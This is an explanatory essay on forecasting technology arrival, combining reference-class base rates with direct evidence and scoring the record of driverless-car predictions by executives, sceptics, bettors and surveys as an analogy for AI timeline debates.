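# Combining the record of failed technology forecasts with direct evidence: driverless cars and AI timelines

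## Two ways to forecast when a technology will arrive

A forecaster can estimate when a technology will arrive by looking at how long comparable developments took and how earlier forecasts of them turned out. Another way is to study the technology itself, including what it does now, how fast it is improving and what obstacles remain. The two methods often give different answers. Driverless cars are a well-documented case. Companies announced dates for years and missed them, but paid driverless service then spread to more than a dozen US cities. The same disagreement appears in the debate over AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some very high level of ability or influence.

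### The curriculum project

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman convinced officials in Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making. His *Beware the 'inside view'* gives the fullest account of what followed. His team included experienced teachers, some psychology students and Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert on curricula. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and had run a few sample lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to hand the ministry a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and centred on two.

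Next he asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onward. Fox knew of quite a few. About 40 percent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average in skills and resources. Yet a few minutes earlier Fox, like everyone else, had written down an estimate of about two years. The team carried on anyway. The book took eight years, and by then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm and no one ever used the book.

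Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named the two approaches. The *inside view* forecasts from the details of the case and a model of how it will unfold: so many chapters to write, so many months for each, a little added for safety. The *outside view* sets those details aside and forecasts from the statistics of a *reference class*, a set of past cases chosen for their similarity to the present one. The frequency of an outcome within that class is its *base rate*. Fox's reference class was teams writing a new curriculum, and the base rate of failure was 40 percent. (People now use "outside view" for much else, including trend extrapolation and plain intuition, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* complains.)

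Kahneman attributes the bad estimate partly to the team's extrapolating from early chapters, which were easier than the later ones and written when commitment was at its peak. He attributes it more to events that nobody could have listed beforehand, such as the divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies that delayed the book. This second problem applies to any plan. Each such event is improbable, but there are so many possible ones that a large project will probably meet some. An estimate built from a plan leaves these events out because it covers only the steps the planners thought of, while the durations of finished projects already include the resulting delays. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, trace over-optimistic forecasts in organisations to the same habit of treating each problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past.

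The story is weak evidence, as Kahneman acknowledges. The reference class was one man's recollection. Kahneman calls it a fluke that the eight-year outcome was so close to Fox's estimate of seven to ten years, and says this should not count in the method's favour. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) says he has told the story so often that he is no longer sure whether he remembers the event or the telling. He adds that choosing a reference class is often difficult, though in this case it was easy. The episode does illustrate well that a person can know the relevant statistics and still not use them.

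Kahneman's approach also uses the details of the case. The base rate gives a baseline, the prediction one would make knowing only the category, and the forecaster then adjusts it using information about the case. For example, Fox's remark that the team was a little below average made a grim baseline slightly worse. Kahneman and Tversky turned this into a procedure for correcting forecasts, and planners have adopted a version of it. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association encouraged its members in 2005 to use reference classes in addition to their traditional methods.

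For technology, the inside view relies mostly on *object-level evidence*, meaning evidence about the technology itself, such as miles driven, crash rates or test results. The outside view can use two kinds of statistics that are easy to confuse. One is how long past projects took, which is what Fox reported. The other is a *track record*, a list of past forecasts by a person, group or field, with how each turned out. A field can have a poor track record even if its projects take an ordinary amount of time, because its members announce dates that are too early. Such a record is a good reason to distrust the next announced date, but a much weaker reason to think the technology will never arrive.

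### Odds and Bayes' rule

Moving from a baseline in the light of new evidence is a problem with an exact solution, provided that one can supply the numbers. It is easiest to state in odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p): a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. To go back, divide the odds by one plus the odds. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, then takes this form:

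posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the forecast event will happen, divided by its probability if the event will not happen.

Suppose similar companies have met one in five of their announced launch dates, so the prior odds that the next company will meet its date are 1 to 4. (All figures in this example are invented.) Six months before the date, the company starts to carry its own employees with nobody at the wheel. By that point, 60 percent of companies that go on to meet their dates have done this, compared with 10 percent of those that miss. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60 percent. Now suppose the company had released only a polished film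 of a test drive. Perhaps 90 percent of companies that meet their dates release such a film, but so do 75 percent of those that miss. The ratio would then be 1.2, and the probability would rise only from 20 to 23 percent.

A forecaster can combine the two views by taking the prior odds from the base rate and the likelihood ratio from the object-level evidence. How far the evidence should move the forecast depends on how often failing projects produce it too, not on how impressive it looks. Someone who has studied only the car being forecast can't know that frequency, because it is a fact about past cases. This is one reason a strong inside view can go wrong even when every observation in it is correct.

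A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only if each ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. For example, a test drive and ten newspaper reports of it are one piece of evidence. Similarly, a forecaster who has set the prior odds low because of past failures should not lower the forecast again for the same failures.

### Scoring a forecast

We can compare ways of forecasting by scoring them, and two scores matter here. One is *calibration*, the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they give a 70 percent chance will happen. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because a 70 percent forecast allows for either result.

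The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

If companies keep two of ten announced launch dates, an enthusiast who gave each date a 90 percent chance gets an average Brier score of 0.65, where lower is better. Someone who knew the base rate and gave each 20 percent gets 0.16 and is perfectly calibrated, but cannot tell the two good announcements from the eight bad ones. A third forecaster, who gave 60 percent to the two that came true and 10 percent to the rest, gets 0.04 despite being less well calibrated than the second, because the Brier score also rewards telling cases apart.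 Relying on the base rate alone is therefore a respectable but limited strategy. Direct evidence can improve on it if the forecaster reads that evidence well.

Neither measure can be applied to most public forecasts of technology. A bare date, like the two years that Kahneman wrote on the blackboard, includes no probability. Many forecasts also lack *resolution criteria*, the stated conditions that decide whether a forecast came true, and this has mattered a great deal for driverless cars.

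### Four events called the arrival of self-driving

SAE International, an engineers' association, sets out the standard vocabulary in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while the person watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, still under set conditions, the system can bring the car to a safe state by itself, so no one needs to be ready to take over. Level 5 removes the set conditions. SAE International avoids the word "self-driving" because people use it for anything from a car with no driver present to a system that performs any part of the driving.

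The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, not how hard the driving is. A system's *operational design domain* is SAE International's term for the conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. SAE treats a level stated without a domain as an incomplete description. Shuttles on enclosed courses at airports have worked at Level 4 for decades, so a forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" had already come true when it was made, unless the forecaster also specified the roads.

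People have treated at least four different events as the arrival of self-driving. One was a demonstration in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in a small car with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Waymo (2020), the driverless-car company that grew out of Google's project, calls this the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads.

Another is a paid driverless service in one area. On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened its driverless cars in metropolitan Phoenix to members of its public ride service, and soon to anyone with the app. These were *robotaxis*, cars for hire with no human driver, which usually keep to a mapped area. Waymo had already been running paid driverless rides for about a year for a small group of riders who had signed non-disclosure agreements, so a forecaster could defend either 2019 or 2020 as the arrival date.

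Service in many cities took much longer. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) put the company's total at 14 cities on 1 September 2026. Two weeks later Waymo added Las Vegas with a few dozen vehicles, where Amazon's Zoox had begun selling driverless rides the month before, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. The dates again depend on what one counts, because Waymo let in riders gradually and not everyone in San Diego and Tampa could hail a car until mid-October. Regulators can also delay a launch, and such a delay may tell us little about the car. Waymo planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but in the middle of that month no operator had permission to sell driverless rides there, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*.

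The last is a car that drives anywhere, which SAE International calls Level 5. Throughout its region of the world, such a car must handle all road conditions in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary vehicle. Waymo's service is not Level 5. In October 2026 Waymo gave its Las Vegas service area as 24 square miles, and it was still expanding its areas elsewhere piece by piece. Such a boundary does not by itself show that the cars would fail outside it, since companies also set boundaries for reasons of revenue and risk.

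A person who said in 2015 that self-driving cars would arrive by the end of 2020 could have meant several things. If they meant a demonstration, the forecast came true within the year. If they meant paid service in one area, it came true twelve weeks before the deadline. If they meant service in 14 cities, it was about six years too early, and if they meant a car that drives anywhere, it was wrong. Any track record for the field depends on which meaning the scorer uses.

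### Why driverless cars come up in arguments about AI

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Authors set different thresholds, but they all mean something with no close precedent, so there is no equivalent of Fox's list of curriculum teams. People look for the nearest comparison instead, and driverless cars are an obvious candidate. They depend on machine learning, as current AI systems do. Capable people with money at stake also publicly predicted when they would arrive, and enough time has passed to check those predictions.

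Those who expect a long wait for transformative AI point to the years between the first impressive driverless trips and a service that people could use. They argue that a system that handles ordinary situations may still be years away from handling rare ones, and that builders underestimate how long this takes. Others reply that the service did arrive, and that anyone who had stopped paying attention because of the missed dates would have been unprepared. They add that a car must be safe around bystanders from its first day and needs vehicles, depots and permits in every city, while much AI work happens on computers, where mistakes often do little harm and a new version can reach every user at once. How much the driving record should count depends largely on whether the delays came from the difficulty of making AI reliable or from problems specific to driverless cars.

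AI forecasts also depend on what counts as arrival. It could mean that a laboratory demonstrates a system that does some valuable kind of work, that a company sells that work in one trade, that many trades adopt it, or that the economy as a whole changes. The definition of transformative AI refers to the last of these. Two forecasters who agree about what AI systems will be able to do in a given year can therefore predict dates for transformative AI that are many years apart if they disagree about how long the later steps take.

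## Public forecasts for driverless cars since 2010 and how they came out

In September 2012, at the signing of a California law on testing self-driving cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said "you can count on one hand the number of years" before ordinary people can experience self-driving cars, according to eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*. Naughton (2012), in *Google's self-guided car isn't just about automobiles*, reported the announcement as a plan to bring the cars to market in five years. These are different forecasts, because a company can give people rides without putting a car on sale.

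Three years later reporters asked Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, when people might be able to buy such a car. He indicated about four years, according to Fortune (2015), and said his goal was for his 12-year-old son not to need a driving licence, which Californians can get at 16. A University of Maryland page from the same period lists a separate Google plan to offer the public a car with no steering wheel or pedals in 2020.

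Carmakers and their suppliers then announced their own dates. The Guardian Nigeria's *Your next car may be driverless* reported Ford's plan a week after Ford announced it. Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts* recorded statements by Audi and the chipmaker Nvidia, and Nextgov's *A Timeline of When Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* (2017) included Elon Musk's promise that a Tesla would cross the United States. Nissan gave its date in a press release, General Motors in a presentation to investors, and the ride-hailing company Lyft in an essay by its president, John Zimmer.

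| Forecaster | Made | Due | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | Sept 2012 | Sept 2017 | Ordinary people can experience a self-driving car | Missed; Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Nissan | Aug 2013 | 2020 | Several commercially viable self-driving models are ready | Missed; Nissan's cars still needed a supervising driver |
| Google | 2015 or earlier | 2020 | Its car without steering wheel or pedals is available to the public | Partly met; the public got driverless rides in 2020, but in a different vehicle |
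| Chris Urmson, Google | Oct 2015 | Oct 2019 | People can buy a self-driving car | Missed |
| Ford | Aug 2016 | 2021 | Ford releases a self-driving car without steering wheel or pedals | Missed; Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, in 2022 |
| Lyft | Sept 2016 | Sept 2021 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Oct 2016 | End of 2017 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | Missed |
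| Audi | Jan 2017 | 2020 | An Audi that really drives itself is available | Missed |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Oct 2017 | Oct 2021 | Fully autonomous cars are on the road | Met, if Waymo's cars near Phoenix count |
| General Motors | Nov 2017 | 2019 | GM runs driverless taxis at scale in big cities | Missed; its subsidiary Cruise began a small paid night service in San Francisco in 2022 |

### Brooks's chart of executive forecasts

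Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has tallied forecasts like these for years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) charts twenty of them, mostly from senior executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025. By his count, all eighteen missed their dates and none has come true since.

The chart uses a snapshot of published forecasts from 27 March 2017, according to Brooks (2021) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*. He then counted 21 forecasts, not twenty. Some companies had withdrawn their dates before those dates arrived. In 2014, for example, Daimler's chairman said fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025. In November 2019 the company announced a "reality check" and questioned how much money the technology would make, according to Brooks (2020) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*.

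All eighteen forecasts failed, but this is weaker evidence of a low success rate than it would be if the forecasts were independent. If eighteen independent forecasts each had a 15 percent chance of success, the chance that all would fail is 0.85 to the power of 18, or about 5 percent, so the true success rate would probably be below 15 percent. But executives made these forecasts within a few years of each other, about the same technology, while reading about each other's plans. If ordinary traffic was harder for a computer than the whole industry believed, that one mistake would make most of the forecasts fail.

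The chart also covers something narrower than whether driverless cars arrived. Ford's forecast was about its own cars, so Waymo's success doesn't make it correct. A new technology can arrive on schedule even if most of the companies that promised it fail, and the companies here spent heavily. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) reports that Ford and Volkswagen had put $3.6 billion into Argo when they closed it. GM had spent $10 billion on Cruise when it gave up in December 2024.

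### Elon Musk's forecasts

Musk made at least 37 dated forecasts about self-driving Teslas between September 2013 and January 2026. Of these, 28 failed, four came partly true and two came true. The other three are still pending and are due by the end of December 2026. Excluding those three, 28 of 34 forecasts failed, or 82 percent.

The successes were modest. In June 2025 a Tesla drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to a buyer's home, on the schedule Musk had given that month. In April 2026 Tesla started producing the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, though very slowly. Musk's forecast of an unsupervised paid taxi service in Austin was one of the forecasts that came partly true. The service opened on time in June 2025, but with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat of each car.

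Most of these 34 forecasts restate one claim, that a Tesla will soon drive itself without supervision, and those all fail for as long as the claim is false. The 34 are therefore not separate tests of Musk's judgment, let alone of the technology. The successes are double counted too, since the start of Cybercab production makes one forecast true and another, from October 2024, partly true.

Statisticians have a standard correction for observations that move together. If n forecasts all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about the underlying success rate as this number of independent ones:

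effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 34 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 34 / 17.5, or about two. Nobody has measured the correlation, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but any substantial value would reduce the effective number to a handful.

The repeated misses are evidence about Musk's reliability as a forecaster. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In May 2017 he thought a driver would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. In November 2018 he expected full self-driving the next year, and in May 2023 he expected it that same year. A forecaster who learned from missed dates would at some point have predicted a longer wait. By Brooks's count, October 2024 marked the 11th year in a row that Musk had promised the same milestone for the following year. After several such misses, we learn very little from a new date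 Musk gives and little more when he misses it.

### Scoring the sceptics

Brooks's forecasts should be checked in the same way, and they can be, because he published them with dates in January 2018 and has reviewed them every year. Most take the form "no earlier than". He wrote that driverless taxis with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours would come to a major US city no earlier than 2022. They would reach ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. A taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area, would come no earlier than 2032.

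His forecasts about the spread of the service have done well. Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 and passed ten during 2026, so the ten-city forecast was right and fairly close. The 50-city forecast will almost certainly be right too, since Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027 to prove it wrong.

In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one in his 2032 forecast, eight years earlier than he had predicted. He gave two reasons for not conceding the forecast. One was that the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. He took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, and the car rarely dropped him right at his house. That objection fits the wording of the forecast, which was about arbitrary stopping points.

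His other objection, which he makes more often, is that people still help the cars. When a Waymo car sends a request for *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere gives it guidance but doesn't steer. Brooks gives the example of telling a car to move into the next lane and go around a truck that is not going to move. He argues that companies promised cars that would drive themselves with no further human input, and that the economic case for driverless taxis depended on removing the cost of the driver. If each car still needs some human attention, that case is weaker and the service will spread more slowly. Companies do not advertise how often people assist the cars. In January 2025 Brooks cited reports of one intervention every one to two miles, and a year later he put it at every few miles.

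This is a good argument about costs, but a weaker one about whether his forecast failed. The 2018 forecast did not mention remote helpers, but in January 2019, before Waymo's driverless service began, Brooks added that "driverless" must mean no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Advising a car that drives itself is not obviously operating it. SAE International's taxonomy separates remote assistance from remote driving and allows remote assistance for driverless vehicles.

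Brooks has also applied his test unevenly. In January 2020 he gave several reasons for not counting Waymo's service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Some were fair, including that Chandler is not a major city and that the service was not open to the public. But he also objected that the cars did not run in the rain, although his forecast explicitly allowed for limits on weather. In 2022 he took three rides with Cruise in San Francisco and called it a truly driverless taxi service. He withdrew this in January 2024, after Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. Then Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, relaxed the rule to count Waymo-style services towards the 50-city forecast, because the world had "changed out from under" him. If they count there, they should also count for the 2032 forecast, which would make that forecast eight years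 too pessimistic.

Brooks wrote in 2018 that his milestones were about viable businesses, not demonstrations, so he had a principled reason to exclude small services that lost a lot of money. Cruise was losing $5 million a day when he rode in its cars. His later tables mistakenly give 2021 for the first restricted service instead of the original 2022, although he says he has never altered the original dates. The result is the same with either date, because October 2020 is earlier than both and Cruise's 2022 launch is not earlier than either.

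The form of Brooks's forecasts also helps his record. A forecast of "no earlier than 2021" is correct if the event happens in 2021, in 2060 or never. Brooks gave that date for the opening of the first motorway lane reserved for driverless cars. None has opened, and he admits that he was technically correct but had expected such lanes. When a whole field runs late, every "by" forecast fails and every "no earlier than" forecast succeeds, and both results reflect the same delay. Someone who knew nothing about cars and answered "no earlier than 2100" to everything would so far have a better record than Brooks.

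How well a forecast scores also depends on when it is scored. In January 2024, shortly after regulators had ordered Cruise off the streets, Hiltzik (2024) judged in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* that Brooks's forecasts had held up very well. Within a year, Brooks himself wrote that Waymo's service appeared to have arrived eight years earlier than he had forecast.

Urmson moved from one camp towards the other. By 2019 he was running his own self-driving company, Aurora, and said driverless cars would join the roads over the next "30 to 50 years". In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks (2019) took this as an estimate for cars that can drive anywhere, and as a sign that even the builders now thought the problem very hard. A reader replied with a fuller version of Urmson's view, in which small-scale deployments would come within five years and the phase-in would then take 30 to 50 years.

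The small deployments did come by 2024. Urmson had also spoken that spring of tens of thousands of vehicles within five years, which was far too high, since Waymo had only 1,500 in May 2025. His forecast of a long phase-in can't be scored until 2049 at the earliest. His 2015 estimate of four years was for the first car on sale, while his 2019 estimate of 30 years or more was for the gradual replacement of human drivers, so the second isn't simply a revision of the first.

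### How the failure rate depends on the criteria

Four defensible ways of scoring the ten forecasts in the table at the start of this section give very different failure rates.

| Test | Came true on time | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| By the due date, the public could ride in some company's driverless car somewhere | 6 | 4 |
| The claim as worded, but allowing Google a different vehicle | 2 | 8 |
| The claim exactly as worded | 1 | 9 |
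| The claim exactly as worded, with no remote assistance | 0 | 10 |

The most lenient test counts a forecast as a success if its due date fell after Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix on 8 October 2020. Six forecasts pass, but two of them, from Nissan and Audi, said "by 2020". If the companies meant before the year began, only four pass.

The ten forecasts are a hand-picked sample, so none of these percentages is the failure rate for the industry. Depending on the test, someone could accurately report a rate anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. The lenient test suits a person who wants to know whether the technology was coming, but an investor in Ford or Lyft would need to know whether the claims came true as worded.

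Averages of forecasts are just as sensitive to how the event is defined. In July 2018 the consultancy BDO averaged a range of industry predictions, according to Workplace Insight's *Driverless vehicles will be on our roads within three years* (2018). The average was 11 June 2021 for car companies and 14 March 2020 for ride-hailing companies and technology suppliers. If the event was the opening near Phoenix, both averages were very good forecasts, with the car companies eight months too pessimistic and the others seven months too optimistic. If it was service in ten cities, both were at least four and a half years too early.

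### Slip factors

Calling a forecast "missed" when it came true late leaves out how late it was. The *slip factor* measures this by dividing the actual wait for an event by the forecast wait. A factor of 1 means the event came on time, 2 means it took twice as long as forecast, and anything below 1 means it came early. The table below gives the factor for four claims that came true late, at least on a generous reading, and for Brooks's 2032 forecast.

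| Forecast | Event taken as arrival | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, Oct 2015 | Public driverless rides near Phoenix, Oct 2020 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Brin, Sept 2012 | The same | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| General Motors, Nov 2017 | Cruise's paid service in San Francisco, second half of 2022 | 2.1 | 4.5 to 5.1 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Musk, April 2019 (Tesla taxis by the end of 2020) | Tesla's Austin service with an employee on board, June 2025 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
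| Brooks, Jan 2018 | Waymo in San Francisco, end of 2024 | 14 or more | 7.0 | 0.5 or less |

The late claims took roughly twice as long as forecast, with a wide spread. By that ratio, an announcement of "three years" is better read as "about six" than as "never".

These figures favor the forecasters, though, because each uses the easiest event that could count as arrival. Urmson meant a car that people could buy, GM promised service at scale, and Musk promised more than a million cars. If we take Brin's "ordinary people" to mean residents of a large city, and use San Francisco at the end of 2024 as the arrival, his factor rises from 1.6 to about 2.5.

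The table also leaves out every forecast that has not come true at all. Ford's car was due 5.4 years after the announcement, and more than ten years have now passed, so its slip factor is at least 1.9 and may have no upper limit. Lyft's is at least 2.0. An average of only the completed cases will be too low, because it excludes delays that are still growing.

An error by a factor of two counts the same whether the forecast time was too long or too short. By that measure, Brooks's 2032 forecast was further off than Brin's five-year forecast if Phoenix is the standard, and slightly closer if San Francisco is. Brooks was most accurate about how quickly companies would expand from city to city, and least accurate about what a car could do within one city.

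### Motive and selection

Many of these dates were targets rather than best guesses. Urmson called the date he tied to his son's licence a "goal", and Musk used the same word for the drive from Los Angeles to New York. Companies set ambitious targets for their staff, and a target that a team hits only one time in five may still be sensible.

Early dates also bring in money. Brooks claims that Musk's forecasts repeatedly raised Tesla's share price, and that many buyers paid in advance for driving software because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis. Tesla investors sued over the forecasts in 2023, but a judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism that no reasonable investor would rely on. Business partners can also press for early dates. Urmson said in 2018 that Aurora's partners "would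 like to see" a date of 2020 or 2021. An early date probably helps with hiring too, because engineers would rather join a project that is about to launch.

Forecasters' motives affect what we can learn from the record. If a company would announce a date three to five years away whether or not its cars were nearly ready, the announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It should barely have changed anyone's forecast, and the missed date is weak evidence that the technology is further off than an informed outsider would have thought. The missed date also doesn't show that the engineers' own forecasts were wrong, since we mostly don't know what they believed. Sceptics have motives too. Brooks has built a public reputation on deflating hype, he scores his own forecasts, and he contrasts Waymo's reliance on remote helpers with his own company's robots, which he says need none.

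The record is also skewed by what gets into the news. The same Fortune article that reported Urmson's four-year forecast noted that most car executives expected a commercial self-driving car to be a decade or more away, in 2025 or later. That looks reasonable now, but the headlines did not name those executives. WardsAuto reported a poll of 20 experts who expected fully autonomous urban cars around 2025, with answers ranging from 2019 to 2030. Brooks uses his chart to show how strong the hype was, and it does, but the forecasts in it are not a random sample of what people in the industry thought.

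Lists of dated forecasts, such as Brooks's chart, also leave out forecasts with no single due date. At a conference in 2016, Urmson said that, judging by the newspapers, driverless cars might be three years away or 30, and that "honestly, it's a bit of both", according to Nextgov. That was better than his four-year forecast, since a limited public service opened in 2020 and wide use is still some way off.

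## What surveys, bets and independent forecasters said about driverless cars

Naming an early date for driverless cars could help company executives sell shares and recruit engineers, so we can't tell from their missed dates how hard the technology was to forecast. Researchers, bettors and hobby forecasters had less reason to name an early date. If their forecasts were just as bad, commercial motives can't be the main explanation for the errors.

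### Christiano's ten-city bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride sharing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60 percent, which gave him an expected profit of only $20 on a $100 bet. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he wanted to test the general idea that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology can't yet do.

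His probability fell to between 50 and 60 percent by mid-2017 and below 50 percent by 2018. He conceded in July 2023, when Phoenix was the only city that clearly met the terms. A reader who also counted places where Cruise, a rival, had a waiting list or had only announced a service got to about eight, so he would have lost under almost any interpretation of the terms. The dozen bets count as a single forecast because they all depended on the same event.

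Christiano's account of the people who disagreed with him bears more directly on whether everyone was too optimistic. He reports that almost everyone he talked to in 2016 thought 50 percent was too high, and that the three people he asked who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. This is his recollection of his own acquaintances, but he had lost money to these people and had no obvious reason to flatter them. The bets also partly confirm his account, since nobody should accept even odds against an event they think likely. The bets don't show how common the sceptical view was, because people who agreed with him had no reason to bet.

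Looking back, Christiano thinks the evidence available in 2016 justified a probability of 30 to 40 percent, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. By the Brier score, where lower is better, 10 percent was the much better forecast, scoring 0.01 compared with 0.12 for 35 percent and 0.36 for 60 percent. But one event can't settle which probability was reasonable, and he points out that the pandemic, which nobody in 2016 could have allowed for, was a major setback for ride hailing.

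### When the tenth city opened

When he conceded, Christiano gave a new median forecast of about two and a half years, or the end of January 2026, for when members of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. His median was three and a half years if the cars also had to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. He had raised both numbers within a minute of posting them, and told readers to take that as a sign of how unstable they were.

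On 24 February 2026, Waymo expanded to Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando (Associated Press, 2026), bringing its total to ten metropolitan areas (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026). It reached that total about 31 months after the deadline for the 2016 bets and less than a month after the median date forecast in 2023.

The match isn't exact. Orlando isn't one of the 50 largest cities, but San Jose is, and Waymo already served San Jose as part of the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo also started service in the new cities with invited riders. It opened to everyone in Dallas on 4 August, according to its *From the road* (2026), and in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October. If a city counts only once anyone can hail a car there, the tenth probably qualified between those dates.

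The slip factor is about 1.4 for the 2016 bets, or slightly higher if measured from Christiano's median, which was a little earlier than July 2023. It is between 1.0 and 1.3 for the 2023 forecast. The late company claims had factors of about two, even with the easiest events counted as arrival. Christiano was closer, although his event was harder than most of those, but two forecasts by one person are a very small sample.

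### Truck driving in the 2016 survey of AI researchers

While Christiano was making his bets, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. They reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21 percent) replied. The combined answers gave a 50 percent probability that automating the job of truck driver would be feasible by 2027.

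Researchers from different regions gave similar answers. The median was 10.2 years for those who had been undergraduates in Asia, 10.6 for North America and 13.2 for Europe, or roughly 2026 to 2029. The same groups' answers differed by decades on the automation of all jobs.

Nobody can score this forecast yet, and even a miss would be only mild evidence against it, because a median of 2027 leaves half the probability for later years. The question was also about feasibility, which Grace and colleagues defined for occupations in general as the point when someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. That could happen years before many driverless trucks are on the road. Small differences in the dates don't mean much, because respondents gave different answers depending on whether they were asked for the year that matched a given probability or the probability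 for a given year.

So far, the researchers seem to have been somewhat early. Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence*, published when robotaxis were operating in five US cities, counted only a handful of autonomous trucks in commercial fleets and projected about 25,000 in 2030. Grace and colleagues wrote that self-driving technology might replace millions of driving jobs "over the coming decade". That decade is almost over and the jobs are still there. So academics with no commercial stake in driverless cars could also expect too much, though their "might" makes the forecast a weak one.

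### A forecasting tournament in 2017 and 2018

Surveys like this one ask people for a number once, whereas in a forecasting tournament people can change their probabilities as news comes in, and the organisers score their forecasts. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018) reports on a tournament that ran from July 2017 to August 2018 on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions about cars. Eight of the questions were about self-driving cars, and the table gives the six on their progress, safety or regulation.

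| Question | Early consensus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will a new US law exempt more self-driving cars from safety standards before January 2018? | 30% yes | No |
| Will Waymo launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018? | 75% yes | Yes, under the question's rules |
| Will General Motors test a self-driving car in New York City before April 2018? | 70% yes | No |
| Will Audi sell or lease a car with its Level 3 system before 20 July 2018? | Near 0% yes | No |
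| How many manufacturers will hold California permits for driverless testing on 1 July 2018? | 70% on one to three | None |
| How many accident reports will California receive in the first half of 2018? | Up to 90% on fewer than ten | 26 |

The early probabilities on the four yes-or-no questions add up to 1.75 expected events, and one happened. Forecasters were also too optimistic about the permits and accidents. They were less optimistic than the company announcements, though, and they corrected much of their error. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the eight self-driving questions began with an optimistic consensus, and that the crowd turned pessimistic on five of those before the end.

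Some of the optimism came directly from companies. Forecasters gave General Motors a 70 percent chance of testing in New York, largely because the company seemed committed to doing so. In the first half of January they cut this to about 35 percent because they thought the company was busy with its tests in California. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March, they were nearly certain that General Motors would not test in New York.

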